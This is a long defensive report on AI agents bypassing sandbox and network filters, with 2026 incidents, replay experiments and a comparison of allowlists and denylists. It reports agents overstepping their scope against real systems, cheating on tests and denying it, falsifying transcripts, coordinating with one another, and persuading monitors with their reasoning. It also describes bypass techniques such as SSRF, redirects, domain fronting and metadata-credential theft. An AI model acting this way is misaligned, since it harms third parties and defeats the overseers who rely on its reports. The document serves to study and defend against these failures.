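A prompt that names forbidden systems is a denylist that only the model enforces. It fails if the model loses track of the rule, misjudges whether it applies or doesn't follow it. The prompt doesn't block access, so a model can contact a named system without bypassing anything.

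Anthropic measured how long such an instruction stays effective. It replayed the Mythos 5 incident from points near the harmful actions and inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that the model must not touch any others. Without any such message, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it had read, 55% when it had taken one turn since then, 45% after two turns and 40% after three.

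The inserted message was an allowlist written as an instruction, since it ruled out everything that the task did not name. This solved the problem of incomplete lists, but the model could still disobey it. Anthropic suspects that the momentum of the model's own recent activity overrides the instruction. The Mythos 5 run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so an instruction in its opening prompt would usually have been much further back than three turns. However, the experiment may exaggerate the effect because it started from transcripts in which the model was already pursuing a harmful plan.

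Clear wording helped. When the replay stated unambiguously that Mythos 5 was connected to a live machine on the public internet, the model never continued with its original route to publishing the package, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Opus 4.7 responded mainly to statements about permission. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a registration record that showed the business was years old made almost no difference, but a notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and most of what remained was harmless reading. A firmer note in the user's turn reduced the rate to zero.

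These results are a good reason to write scope rules clearly and repeat them during long tasks. But the rules shouldn't be the only defense, because an agent that breaks one may already have damaged somebody else's system by the time anyone reads the transcript.

### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic's first technical response was a classifier for detecting attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and unexpected internet access. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. It also reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the earlier incidents.

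Ending the task matters because a blocked model may try again. Anthropic tested the incidents against the classifier for Claude Code's auto mode, which refuses dangerous actions but lets the agent continue. The classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions. In a small number of replays, the model often responded to a refusal with a similar action, which the classifier also refused. Anthropic believes the classifier would still have stopped Mythos 5, because the changes the model made were simple. It would have denied only 7% of the internal research model's actions, probably because that run looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow.

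Another weakness of monitors that read a model's reasoning is that the reasoning can persuade them. One monitor that reviewed transcripts after the fact flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's statements that everything was simulated persuaded the monitor too. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%.

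An easier measure is to give the model a way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command to do so did not work. Anthropic replayed the research model's incident with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. When the replays started at the point where its target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. When they started later, after the model had begun debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays. The instruction therefore works best if it is in place before the task goes wrong.

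Anthropic also set requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and added the simulated scenarios to its pre-release tests. It signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate the four incidents. The agreement initially covered eight weeks and gave METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the periods in question.

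In response to the October incidents, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, Rijo reports. The company says the monitoring blocked every case in the October report, although these were cases it already knew about, as with OpenAI's improved monitoring. Cutting the connection does not depend on recognising bad behaviour, but it prevents tests of tasks that need the live web. Someone still has to verify that the connection is off, because the four capture-the-flag incidents happened in environments that were supposed to be offline.

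## Whether an agent should be expected to find the same bypasses

Security researchers had written about redirects and server-side request forgery for years before Claude used short links to get around its fetch tool's limits and OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package mirror. Whether another agent will find such bypasses depends partly on what it is trying to do. An operator may have asked it to search for gaps, an attacker may be steering it through a prompt injection, or it may just be trying to finish its task after a filter blocked the obvious route.

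### Searching, injection and persistence

The firewall experiments are the best earlier evidence on whether an agent can find bypasses when an operator asks it to, because they show that automated search can find gaps in commercial filters. They provide little evidence about whether an agent doing office work would look for a bypass.

With prompt injection, the attacker can work out the bypass beforehand and put it in the text the agent reads. Most of the flaws in Cursor's and Claude Code's command filters fit this pattern, as do CrewAI's browser tool and the expired domain on Salesforce's allowlist. The agent's own skill at finding gaps hardly matters in these cases, because the attack works if somebody has found one and the agent follows the planted instruction.

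An agent may keep trying to get around a block even when there is no attacker and nobody has told it to look for a bypass. Some of Claude's workarounds on real websites are examples, and the Cursor agent that kept starting tumeden's server may be another. The clearest case is the OpenAI agent that tried SSRF because it could not open files for a spreadsheet. The July attack on Hugging Face only partly fits, because the agents had a hacking task but went outside it when they got stuck.

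The Jackson, XStream and content security policy cases did not involve agents. They are evidence of how often filters have gaps, which matters whatever an agent is trying to do.

### Reasons to expect bypasses

Known bypasses are published on the web, in sources such as Tsai's slides and the advisories for Java libraries, and language models train on large amounts of web text. An old bypass stops working once maintainers fix the filter, but programmers keep making the same kinds of mistake. A model that knows about redirect bypasses can test a new filter for one with a single request.

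An experiment in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) suggests how much such knowledge helps. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put models in containers with a deliberate weakness and asked them to get out. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both made much faster early progress when the prompt named the weakness. With more time, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. Finding the weakness is therefore often the slow part, and published research can shorten it.

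Attempts are also cheap. Many runs in this experiment cost about a dollar each, so 5,000 of them would cost about $5,000. One run can contain many attempts.

An agent with a shell usually gets more feedback than the firewall programs did. An error message may show that a proxy refused the connection, that a name does not exist, or that a password is missing, and each suggests a different next step.

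Agents that share a service can also share what they find. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in July 2026. According to METR, more than 50 of them found the main message board within a few hours of its first message and posted over a thousand messages. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that came from the coordinator, sometimes through other agents. Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks because the results would help the others, a risk that an agent working alone would have had little reason to take.

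### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past a filter, independent of the other attempts. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.999^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

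A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts sounds strong, but on these assumptions an agent that tries 5,000 times will almost certainly get through.

Repeated attempts help an agent only if the filter has a gap the agent can reach. Suppose nine out of ten filters have no such gap, and each attempt on the tenth has a 1% chance of success. The average chance per attempt across the ten is 0.1%. If every filter had that 0.1% chance, 5,000 independent attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. In this example, 5,000 attempts on a filter picked at random succeed only about 10% of the time, and more attempts would not help because the agent cannot bypass the other nine filters.

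The designer of a filter seldom knows whether it is sound. Even if 5,000 independent attempts have all failed, the true success rate could be as high as 0.06% per attempt, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that tried 100,000 times would almost certainly succeed.

Real attempts by one model are also far from independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so it succeeded about half the time overall. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run were an independent coin toss, GPT-5 would have solved about 98% of the tasks at least once (1 − 0.5^6), but it solved only about two-thirds. A model that misunderstands a problem will often misunderstand it again, so 5,000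 variations on one bad idea may achieve little more than a single attempt.

Dependence between attempts can also help the agent. An agent that learns from its failures is more likely to succeed on later attempts, and once one agent has posted a working route, others can follow it. Marchand and colleagues found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the available compute, so each tenfold increase added a similar amount. They warn that this holds only on average across many weaknesses. An agent may make no progress on a particular weakness for a long time and then succeed, so failure with little compute does not rule out success with more.

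### When an attempt can end the search

The formula assumes that nothing interrupts the agent. In the longest runs by Marchand and colleagues, some agents crashed the sandbox they were attacking, typically about a tenth of the way through, and could do nothing more.

A monitor can have the same effect without catching every attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the monitor detects one in a hundred failed attempts and ends the search when it does. Each attempt is then about ten times as likely to get the agent stopped as to succeed, so the agent's chance of ever succeeding falls from near certainty to 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01), or about 9%.

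Much of this benefit disappears if the monitor stops only the agent it caught. If 50 agents search separately and each has a 9% chance of finding a bypass, the probability that at least one succeeds is back to about 99%. An alert is therefore much more useful if it pauses the whole group.

### What models could do in 2026

How likely an agent is to find an existing gap depends on its ability, which rose quickly during 2026. METR measures ability by a "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reports that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

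The number of hours is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's method, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

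Increasing the time horizon by the same multiple is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes extrapolation from early progress less reliable, but the recent gains came in the harder range.

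Even 12 hours is longer than a specialist's working day, and many bypasses of URL and command filters probably took less time to find. METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work, with a definite test of success. Finding a bypass also has a definite test, because the agent can see whether the blocked page loads or the forbidden command runs.

Measured rates of vulnerability discovery come from 2025 benchmarks and are now out of date. Marchand and colleagues cite CyberGym, which contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. Agents succeeded 20% of the time on a single try and also discovered 34 unknown flaws. On CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications, agents succeeded 10% of the time against flaws treated as unknown and 13% against flaws treated as already public. The unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents found in Artifactory and Hugging Face are better evidence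 of ability in 2026, although they provide no success rate.

SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark by Marchand and colleagues, is more directly relevant. It has 18 tasks at five levels of difficulty, and the agent succeeds if it retrieves a file from outside its container. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, escaped in about half of their runs. They succeeded 40% of the time at the middle level and never at the top two. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once on every task. It failed in only 14 runs, and in all of those the sandbox stopped responding. Some of the improvement came from letting the newer models use 40 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

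These rates apply to containers with a known weakness, no monitoring and an agent told to escape. They measure how well a model finds an existing gap, and a well-maintained sandbox may not have one. But the models also found four ways out that the researchers had not intended, two of which relied on default login credentials. The specialists who built the sandbox-escape test overlooked these gaps, so an ordinary development team could easily miss similar ones.

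### Whether the incidents are representative

A sceptic can reply that the 2026 incidents are a biased sample, because companies publish reports when something goes wrong but not when an agent meets a filter and gives up. The rates that are available are low. Anthropic's first review found a problem in about one run in 23,500. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's model card for Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses).

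Such rates are reassuring for someone who runs an agent twice a day, but less so for a large company, because 0.01% of 100 million completions is 10,000 completions with a circumvention. An agent also produces many completions per task, so the share of tasks with a circumvention would be higher than the share of completions.

Some of the evidence comes from planned tests, which reduces the problem of selective reporting. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Cheating on a test differs from getting past a filter, but in both cases the model reaches its goal by a route that the rules exclude. OpenAI also says AISI told it on August 3 that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had in some cases gone beyond the scope of a routine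 cyber evaluation.

Another objection is that developers had weakened the safeguards, or that the prompts asked for hacking. The hundredfold drop under ChatGPT's production instructions and software supports this objection for ordinary products. But Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) notes that some of OpenAI's agents cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals but had observed "a willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks", which is enough to make an agent persist.

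Developers can also train models to probe less. That would fit the lower rates for newer models in Anthropic's simulations and the absence of escapes from Anthropic's own sandbox tooling. The protection this gives depends on the difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do.

### Ability and tendency

A model's ability to find a bypass can increase while its tendency to try decreases. Mythos Preview was much better at escaping containers than earlier models, yet according to the same summary of its model card, its rate of destructive actions in a coding test was 18–25%, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. The tests supplied the beginning of the model's response, so these are not rates for normal use.

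Marchand and colleagues recorded how often models stopped working on a task before their budget ran out, which gives a rough measure of persistence.

| Model on SandboxEscapeBench | Runs in which it escaped | Failed runs in which it gave up early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 92.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 80.0% |

Haiku 4.5 never gave up but seldom succeeded. GPT-5.2 escaped more often, even though it nearly always gave up when it failed and about 46% of its runs contained refusal language. Its score may understate its ability, because a run that ends early doesn't show much about what the model could have done with the rest of its budget. A safety test that records only successful escapes would not separate a model's ability from its willingness to keep trying.

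An agent's tendency to use a bypass also depends on whether it recognises the action as risky. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents (2026)*, a survey of research on containing coding agents, describes RedCode, a benchmark with more than 4,000 test cases and 19 models. Agents were more likely to refuse risky actions on the operating system than to refuse code with subtle faults. Many bypasses look harmless, such as adding a setting in front of a command or following a short link. An agent that does this may have no reason to think it is crossing a boundary, so training it to respect boundaries may not prevent the bypass.

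A sandbox designer should therefore plan around the agent's ability to find bypasses rather than its tendency to look for them, and assume that it can find any gap within its reach. One successful escape in a test is enough to prove the ability, but even after a thousand runs without an attempt, the agent may still try to escape when a task is impossible or the instructions change. A low tendency doesn't help if the operator has asked the agent to look for bypasses, and it helps against prompt injection only if the agent refuses to follow the planted text.

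Designers cannot rely for long on agents being unable to find bypasses. In under five months, the best result on SandboxEscapeBench went from succeeding in about half of all runs to completing every task at least once. Cheaper models soon catch up. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Users can retrain an open-weight model, which may remove any restraint its developer trained into it.

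Tendency is harder to measure because most of the evidence comes from the agents' own transcripts. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found such falsifications, all on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

AISI addressed both properties after an incident of its own. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, agents with internet access had taken sustained action that went beyond their task and was directed against real people. Before resuming its highest-risk evaluations, AISI tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and changed the design of the evaluations. Better-designed tasks may give agents less reason to misbehave, while tighter network controls limit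 what they can reach if they do.

A low tendency to probe boundaries is still useful, partly because it makes monitoring practical. Staff can pause the evaluation to investigate every alert if agents rarely probe a boundary. But when thousands of agents probe it every day, staff will start to treat the alerts as routine, as OpenAI's on-call team did in June when it let the run continue.

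## Allowlists and denylists compared as sandbox boundaries

If designers must assume that an agent can find any gap within its reach, the boundary should have as few gaps as possible. An allowlist usually has fewer than a denylist. But many of the filters and sandboxes that researchers or agents bypassed in 2025 and 2026 already used allowlists, so an allowlist alone is not enough.

| Point of comparison | Denylist | Allowlist | Case |
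|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted items | Pass | Fail, or wait for approval | ssrfcheck let through about 268 million multicast addresses that its list omitted |
| Upkeep | The author has to keep up with everything harmful | The author has to keep up with everything users need | Jackson's maintainers blocked about 90 classes and never finished |
| Visibility of errors | A missing entry draws no complaints | A missing entry draws complaints, but an overly broad or outdated one does not | An expired domain stayed on a Salesforce allowlist until a security company found it |
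| Dependence on correct parsing | High | High | Cursor's allowlist missed commands nested inside permitted ones |
| Power of each entry | An entry that is too narrow blocks too little | An entry permits everything the item can do | Claude Code's approval of Hugging Face covered pages that anyone could publish |
| Onward reach through permitted services | Unlimited by the list | Unlimited by the list | OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package mirror |

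### What an allowlist removes and what it keeps

An allowlist stops new domains and odd spellings of internal addresses because nobody added them, and it is easier to keep up to date.

Even a typing mistake does less harm in an allowlist than in a denylist. An IPv6 address written without brackets can be ambiguous, because its last digits may be part of the address or a port number. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's sandbox blocks every possible reading of such an entry in a denylist. If it cannot parse the entry at all, it blocks nothing, so the destination stays open. In an allowlist, it takes the narrower reading or drops the entry, which leaves the destination closed if the entry is unreadable.

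Allowlists still depend on parsing. The network proxies in Claude Code's and Docker's sandboxes allow or block connections by host name and do not inspect encrypted traffic by default. Anthropic and Docker both warn that a program may be able to name a permitted site and reach a different one behind it, a technique called domain fronting. Anthropic suggests that operators who need a stronger guarantee use a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic. Such a proxy can read everything that passes through it, including passwords, so it becomes a valuable target for attackers.

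Entries that permit too much, the main fault in content security policies, also remain a problem. In the extreme case, one entry turns an allowlist into a denylist. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes an allow rule that matches every public host the user has not denied, so a user who adds it has to list the bad destinations. OpenAI advises users to prefer narrower rules.

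### One policy written both ways

Suppose a developer asks an agent to move a web application to a newer version of its framework. The agent needs packages from a mirror on the company's network and pages from two documentation sites. The framework's makers run one, and the other is part of a large code-hosting site where anyone can publish.

As a denylist, the policy might let the agent contact any destination except known malicious sites, known file-sharing services, the cloud's metadata service, and internal addresses other than the package mirror. As an allowlist, it would let the agent contact only the package mirror, the framework's site and the code-hosting site.

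While reading a page on the code-hosting site, the agent finds a planted instruction to send the application's settings to a domain that an attacker registered that morning. Under the denylist, the proxy searches its list of bad sites and does not find the domain. It then looks up the domain's IP address, which is public and therefore outside the forbidden ranges, and opens the connection. The attacker receives the settings even though every check worked as designed. Under the allowlist, the proxy compares the domain with three entries, finds no match and refuses the connection.

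| Destination the agent tries | Under the denylist | Under the allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's new domain | Connects | Refused |
| A harmless third documentation site | Connects | Refused until someone adds it |
| The cloud's metadata service | Refused, if the check covers every spelling, redirect and lookup | Refused, unless a permitted name leads to its address |
| An unlisted site that a documentation page redirects to | Connects | Refused, if the proxy checks every connection |
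| An unlisted site that the package mirror fetches for the agent | Connects | Connects |

The last row is the same for both lists because the mirror makes that request, and the sandbox's proxy checks only requests from the sandbox.

### What the permitted services can contact

The operator therefore has to ask what each of the three permitted services can itself contact.

The package mirror needs some internet access to copy packages, and a flaw in it could give the agent that access, as happened at OpenAI. The operator can use a firewall to limit the mirror to the one public registry it copies from. The operator should also let the agent's account download packages but not upload anything, because agents could otherwise use the mirror to exchange messages.

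The framework's site probably doesn't contact other servers on a visitor's behalf, though the operator should check for features that do, such as a tool for testing web addresses. Even without such features, the agent can send data to the site by putting it in the address of a page it requests. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly record the addresses visitors request. An attacker would need access to those records to get the data.

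The code-hosting site is the most dangerous of the three. Docker and Anthropic both cite GitHub as a domain too broad to permit lightly, because an agent could leak data through content that users publish there. Some such sites also run users' programs, which may have their own internet access. The developer can avoid both risks by saving the documentation into the sandbox beforehand and removing the site from the allowlist.

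If the entry has to stay, the operator can restrict what the agent does with it. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, users of the cloud version of Codex can limit requests to three types that normally only read data. This would stop most attempts to post something, but the agent can still send data out in the address of a read request.

Anthropic's web fetch tool for software developers deals with that gap by fetching only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as in a user's message or a search result, so Claude can't fetch an address it has composed. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, notes that user messages often include text from untrusted sources, so an attacker may still be able to supply an address. But the attacker has to write the address in advance and cannot include data that only the agent has seen. Willison considers a domain allowlist much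 stronger if none of its domains can be used to leak data, but he calls meeting that condition "a tricky proposition".

After these changes, the policy would let the agent download from the package mirror and read the framework's site, and would let the mirror contact one registry. It would have fewer entries than the original allowlist, and each would permit less.

### Defences that name no bad destinations

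A sandbox with no network connection needs no list of destinations. Codex runs commands this way by default. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic's August 2026 report, recommends that the only outside connection in cybersecurity evaluations be to the service that runs the model, and that evaluators verify this before every evaluation.

Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, reports that some security experts think tests of the models with the strongest hacking abilities may need to go further and use an "air-gapped" environment, one with no connection to other networks. The model would then have to run inside that environment too. A company testing its own model could do this, but an outside evaluator would need a copy of the model, which few developers would hand over.

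Many tasks that seem to need the internet only need material from it, which the operator can download beforehand. In Codex's cloud version, a setup script installs packages while the network is on, and the agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access. In the worked example, the setup script could fetch the packages and both sets of documentation, so the agent wouldn't need a mirror. The drawback is that an offline agent can't download another package if it discovers halfway through that it needs one.

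Codex applies a similar idea to web search. By default, it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This reduces exposure to prompt injection, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted because stored pages can also contain planted instructions.

Keeping credentials out of the sandbox limits the damage if the network boundary fails. The cloud version of Codex makes configured secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts. When a task needs a login, Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of the real credential. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, swaps in the real credential when a request goes to a host the user has approved for it, so leaking the placeholder doesn't expose the credential.

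The agent can still use the credential at the approved host for anything the credential allows, so the credential should have narrow permissions and a short lifetime. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and partner agencies, recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete.

Claude Code's sandbox uses an allowlist for network destinations and for writing files, but a denylist for reading them. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, and Anthropic supplies no built-in list of such files to block. The user has to list them, and any credential file the user forgets stays readable.

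### Capital One and Amazon's metadata service

The 2019 Capital One breach is the best-known example of why credentials should be protected at their source. The attacker used server-side request forgery (SSRF) to obtain credentials from the metadata service in Amazon's cloud. The service has the same address on every Amazon virtual machine, and normally only programs on that machine can reach it. Its first version answered any ordinary request from the machine, including one that an outsider had triggered through SSRF.

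An operator could put the service's address on a denylist, but alternate spellings of the address, redirects and DNS rebinding could get around it. In November 2019, about four months after the breach became public, Amazon instead introduced a second version of the service. It requires a program to first get a temporary session token, through a type of request that software does not normally use to fetch pages, and then attach the token to every request for data. The token lasts at most six hours and works only on the machine that issued it.

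Most SSRF flaws let an attacker choose the address of a request but not its HTTP method or headers. An attacker who exploits such a flaw in a link-preview server can still reach the metadata service, but cannot obtain the token needed to get credentials from it. This protection works even if the server's URL filter fails completely.

It does much less against an agent with a shell, because the agent can run a program that carries out both steps. The operator of such an agent also has to block the sandbox's access to the service or keep credentials worth stealing off the machine.

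Customers were slow to adopt the second version because Amazon left the first one available and they had to turn it off themselves. In 2024, the monitoring company Datadog found that fewer than half of the Amazon virtual machines it surveyed required the second version. Amazon had announced that machine types released from mid-2024 would use only the second version unless the customer chose otherwise. That should raise the share of machines requiring it as customers replace older ones, but it doesn't protect machines that still accept first-version requests.

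### Where denylists are useful

A denylist is most defensible for open-ended browsing. OpenAI's article on links says a list of trusted sites is not enough there, because many legitimate sites have redirects that lead elsewhere and strict lists produce so many false alarms that people learn to click through the warnings.

OpenAI instead lets an agent automatically load only the exact addresses that an independent web crawler has already seen. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address containing someone's private data is unlikely to be in its index. If an address is missing from the index, the agent looks for another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI says the user may also see the information the agent would send and can then decide whether to send it.

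This index is in effect an enormous allowlist, compiled automatically instead of maintained by hand. OpenAI says the index protects only against leaks through the web address itself, and that a listed page can still contain harmful instructions. Most operators have no web index of their own, so a denylist of internal addresses, checked at the moment of connection, remains their practical choice for open browsing.

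Denylists also work well against known threats. If attackers are using a domain, one entry blocks it without disrupting anyone's work. In both Codex and Claude Code's sandbox, that entry overrides any broader rule that permits the domain.

A denylist entry can be useful as an alarm even if an agent could easily get around it. Almost no coding task needs the cloud's metadata service, so an attempt to contact it deserves attention. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, which are decoys that trigger an alert when touched. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends that staff prioritize reviewing cases where an agent triggered a guardrail. An agent's first attempts are often crude, so a simple denylist may catch one before the agent finds a subtler route.

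Finally, a denylist can catch some of an allowlist's mistakes. After a host name passes Claude Code's allowlist, the proxy looks up its address and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local addresses, which include the metadata service. Until version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to any address a permitted name resolved to, so the owner of a permitted domain could have pointed that domain at the user's own machine. Claude Code still skips the check when a company's own proxy handles the connection, because that proxy does the lookup.

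Codex makes a similar check and blocks any hostname whose lookup fails. OpenAI acknowledges that this reduces but does not eliminate the risk of DNS rebinding, because Codex does not pin the connection to the address it checked. It recommends additional controls at a lower level of the network for users who may face hostile domain owners.

### What allowlists cost

The most obvious drawback of an allowlist is that it can block legitimate work. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex with ‘unrestricted internet access’ are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist*, a user complained that Codex could reach common package sites but none of the user's own domains, even with full access turned on. The user accepted that OpenAI has to prevent misuse but wanted the limit lifted or at least explained. One post doesn't show how common the problem was.

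Some tools fail even when their destination is on the allowlist. Most database drivers ignore Claude Code's proxy and try to connect directly, which the sandbox prevents. Docker's command-line tool does not work inside the sandbox. Anthropic's remedy is to exclude particular commands from the sandbox, but an excluded command runs with the user's full access to files and the network. If it runs a script from the project folder, the agent can rewrite the script and then run it outside the sandbox. Excluding a command to get one tool working may therefore give the agent far more access than adding a destination to the allowlist would.

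Users also face pressure to widen the allowlist. When a command in Claude Code needs a new domain, the user can approve it for the current session or choose not to be asked again in later sessions either. The second choice saves time on later tasks, while removing an old entry brings no immediate benefit, so the list can grow through individually reasonable decisions until it includes a domain like the code-hosting site.

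One remedy is to make permissions expire. In auto mode, Claude Code can attach a list of the hosts a single command needs, and a separate model reviews the hosts and the command together. If the model approves, the hosts are open to that command only while it runs. Another remedy is to take the decision away from individual users. Administrators can have Claude Code refuse every unlisted domain without asking, but then they have to handle requests for new entries, and slow answers will encourage people to work outside the sandbox.

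Blocking work that a task requires can also lead agents to probe their sandbox, as some of OpenAI's agents did when given impossible tasks. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it. An operator with a strict allowlist would need to try the task under the same restrictions the agent will face.

### Current advice and where it differs

Anthropic, OpenAI and the public bodies agree that an agent should have only the access its task requires and that no single control is enough. They differ more on the defaults, who should approve exceptions and how much access a dangerous test should have.

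As of June 2026, Codex's documentation describes a sandbox that is on by default and has no network access. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and it then permits no domains at first. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. Anthropic's example settings for organisations that want to require sandboxing turn the sandbox on, stop Claude Code from starting without it, and prevent Claude from retrying a failed command outside it. Individual users would be safer if these settings were the default, although Claude Code would then refuse to start on native Windows, where the sandbox does not work.

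*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends human approval wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, and gives outbound network connections as an example. It says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Both companies, however, let users delegate many of these approval decisions to a second model. In Codex, that model can approve low-risk and medium-risk requests but must deny critical ones. If the review breaks down, Codex does not carry out the action.

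A person who has to approve hundreds of connection requests a day will soon stop reading them, so human approval seems most useful for adding a new destination to a shared list. A second model used as the reviewer doesn't get tired, but a persuasive agent may mislead it, as Mythos 5's written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

Anthropic's default for high-risk tests is stricter than OpenAI's. It permits only the connection to the model, while OpenAI also allows a service with stored web content for workflows that need it. Anthropic tells evaluators to have the model try to escape the sandbox before the real evaluation. They should run this trial without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly.

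In August 2026, after the summer's incidents, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for agents (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The NCSC also helped AISI tighten its test environment, and by October 1 AISI was able to resume most of its evaluations.

The ASD's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on November 12, 2026, covers tests in which agents can use tools, credentials or networks, or in which developers have reduced a model's safeguards. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and tells operators to use short-lived credentials and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It does not cover agents in everyday use and refers readers to the May guidance for those.

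The May guidance recommends an allowlist for the tools an agent may use and includes denylists among its additional guardrails. It is less specific about network destinations than OpenAI and Anthropic are about their own systems. OpenAI is restricting its research systems to approved destinations, and Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.
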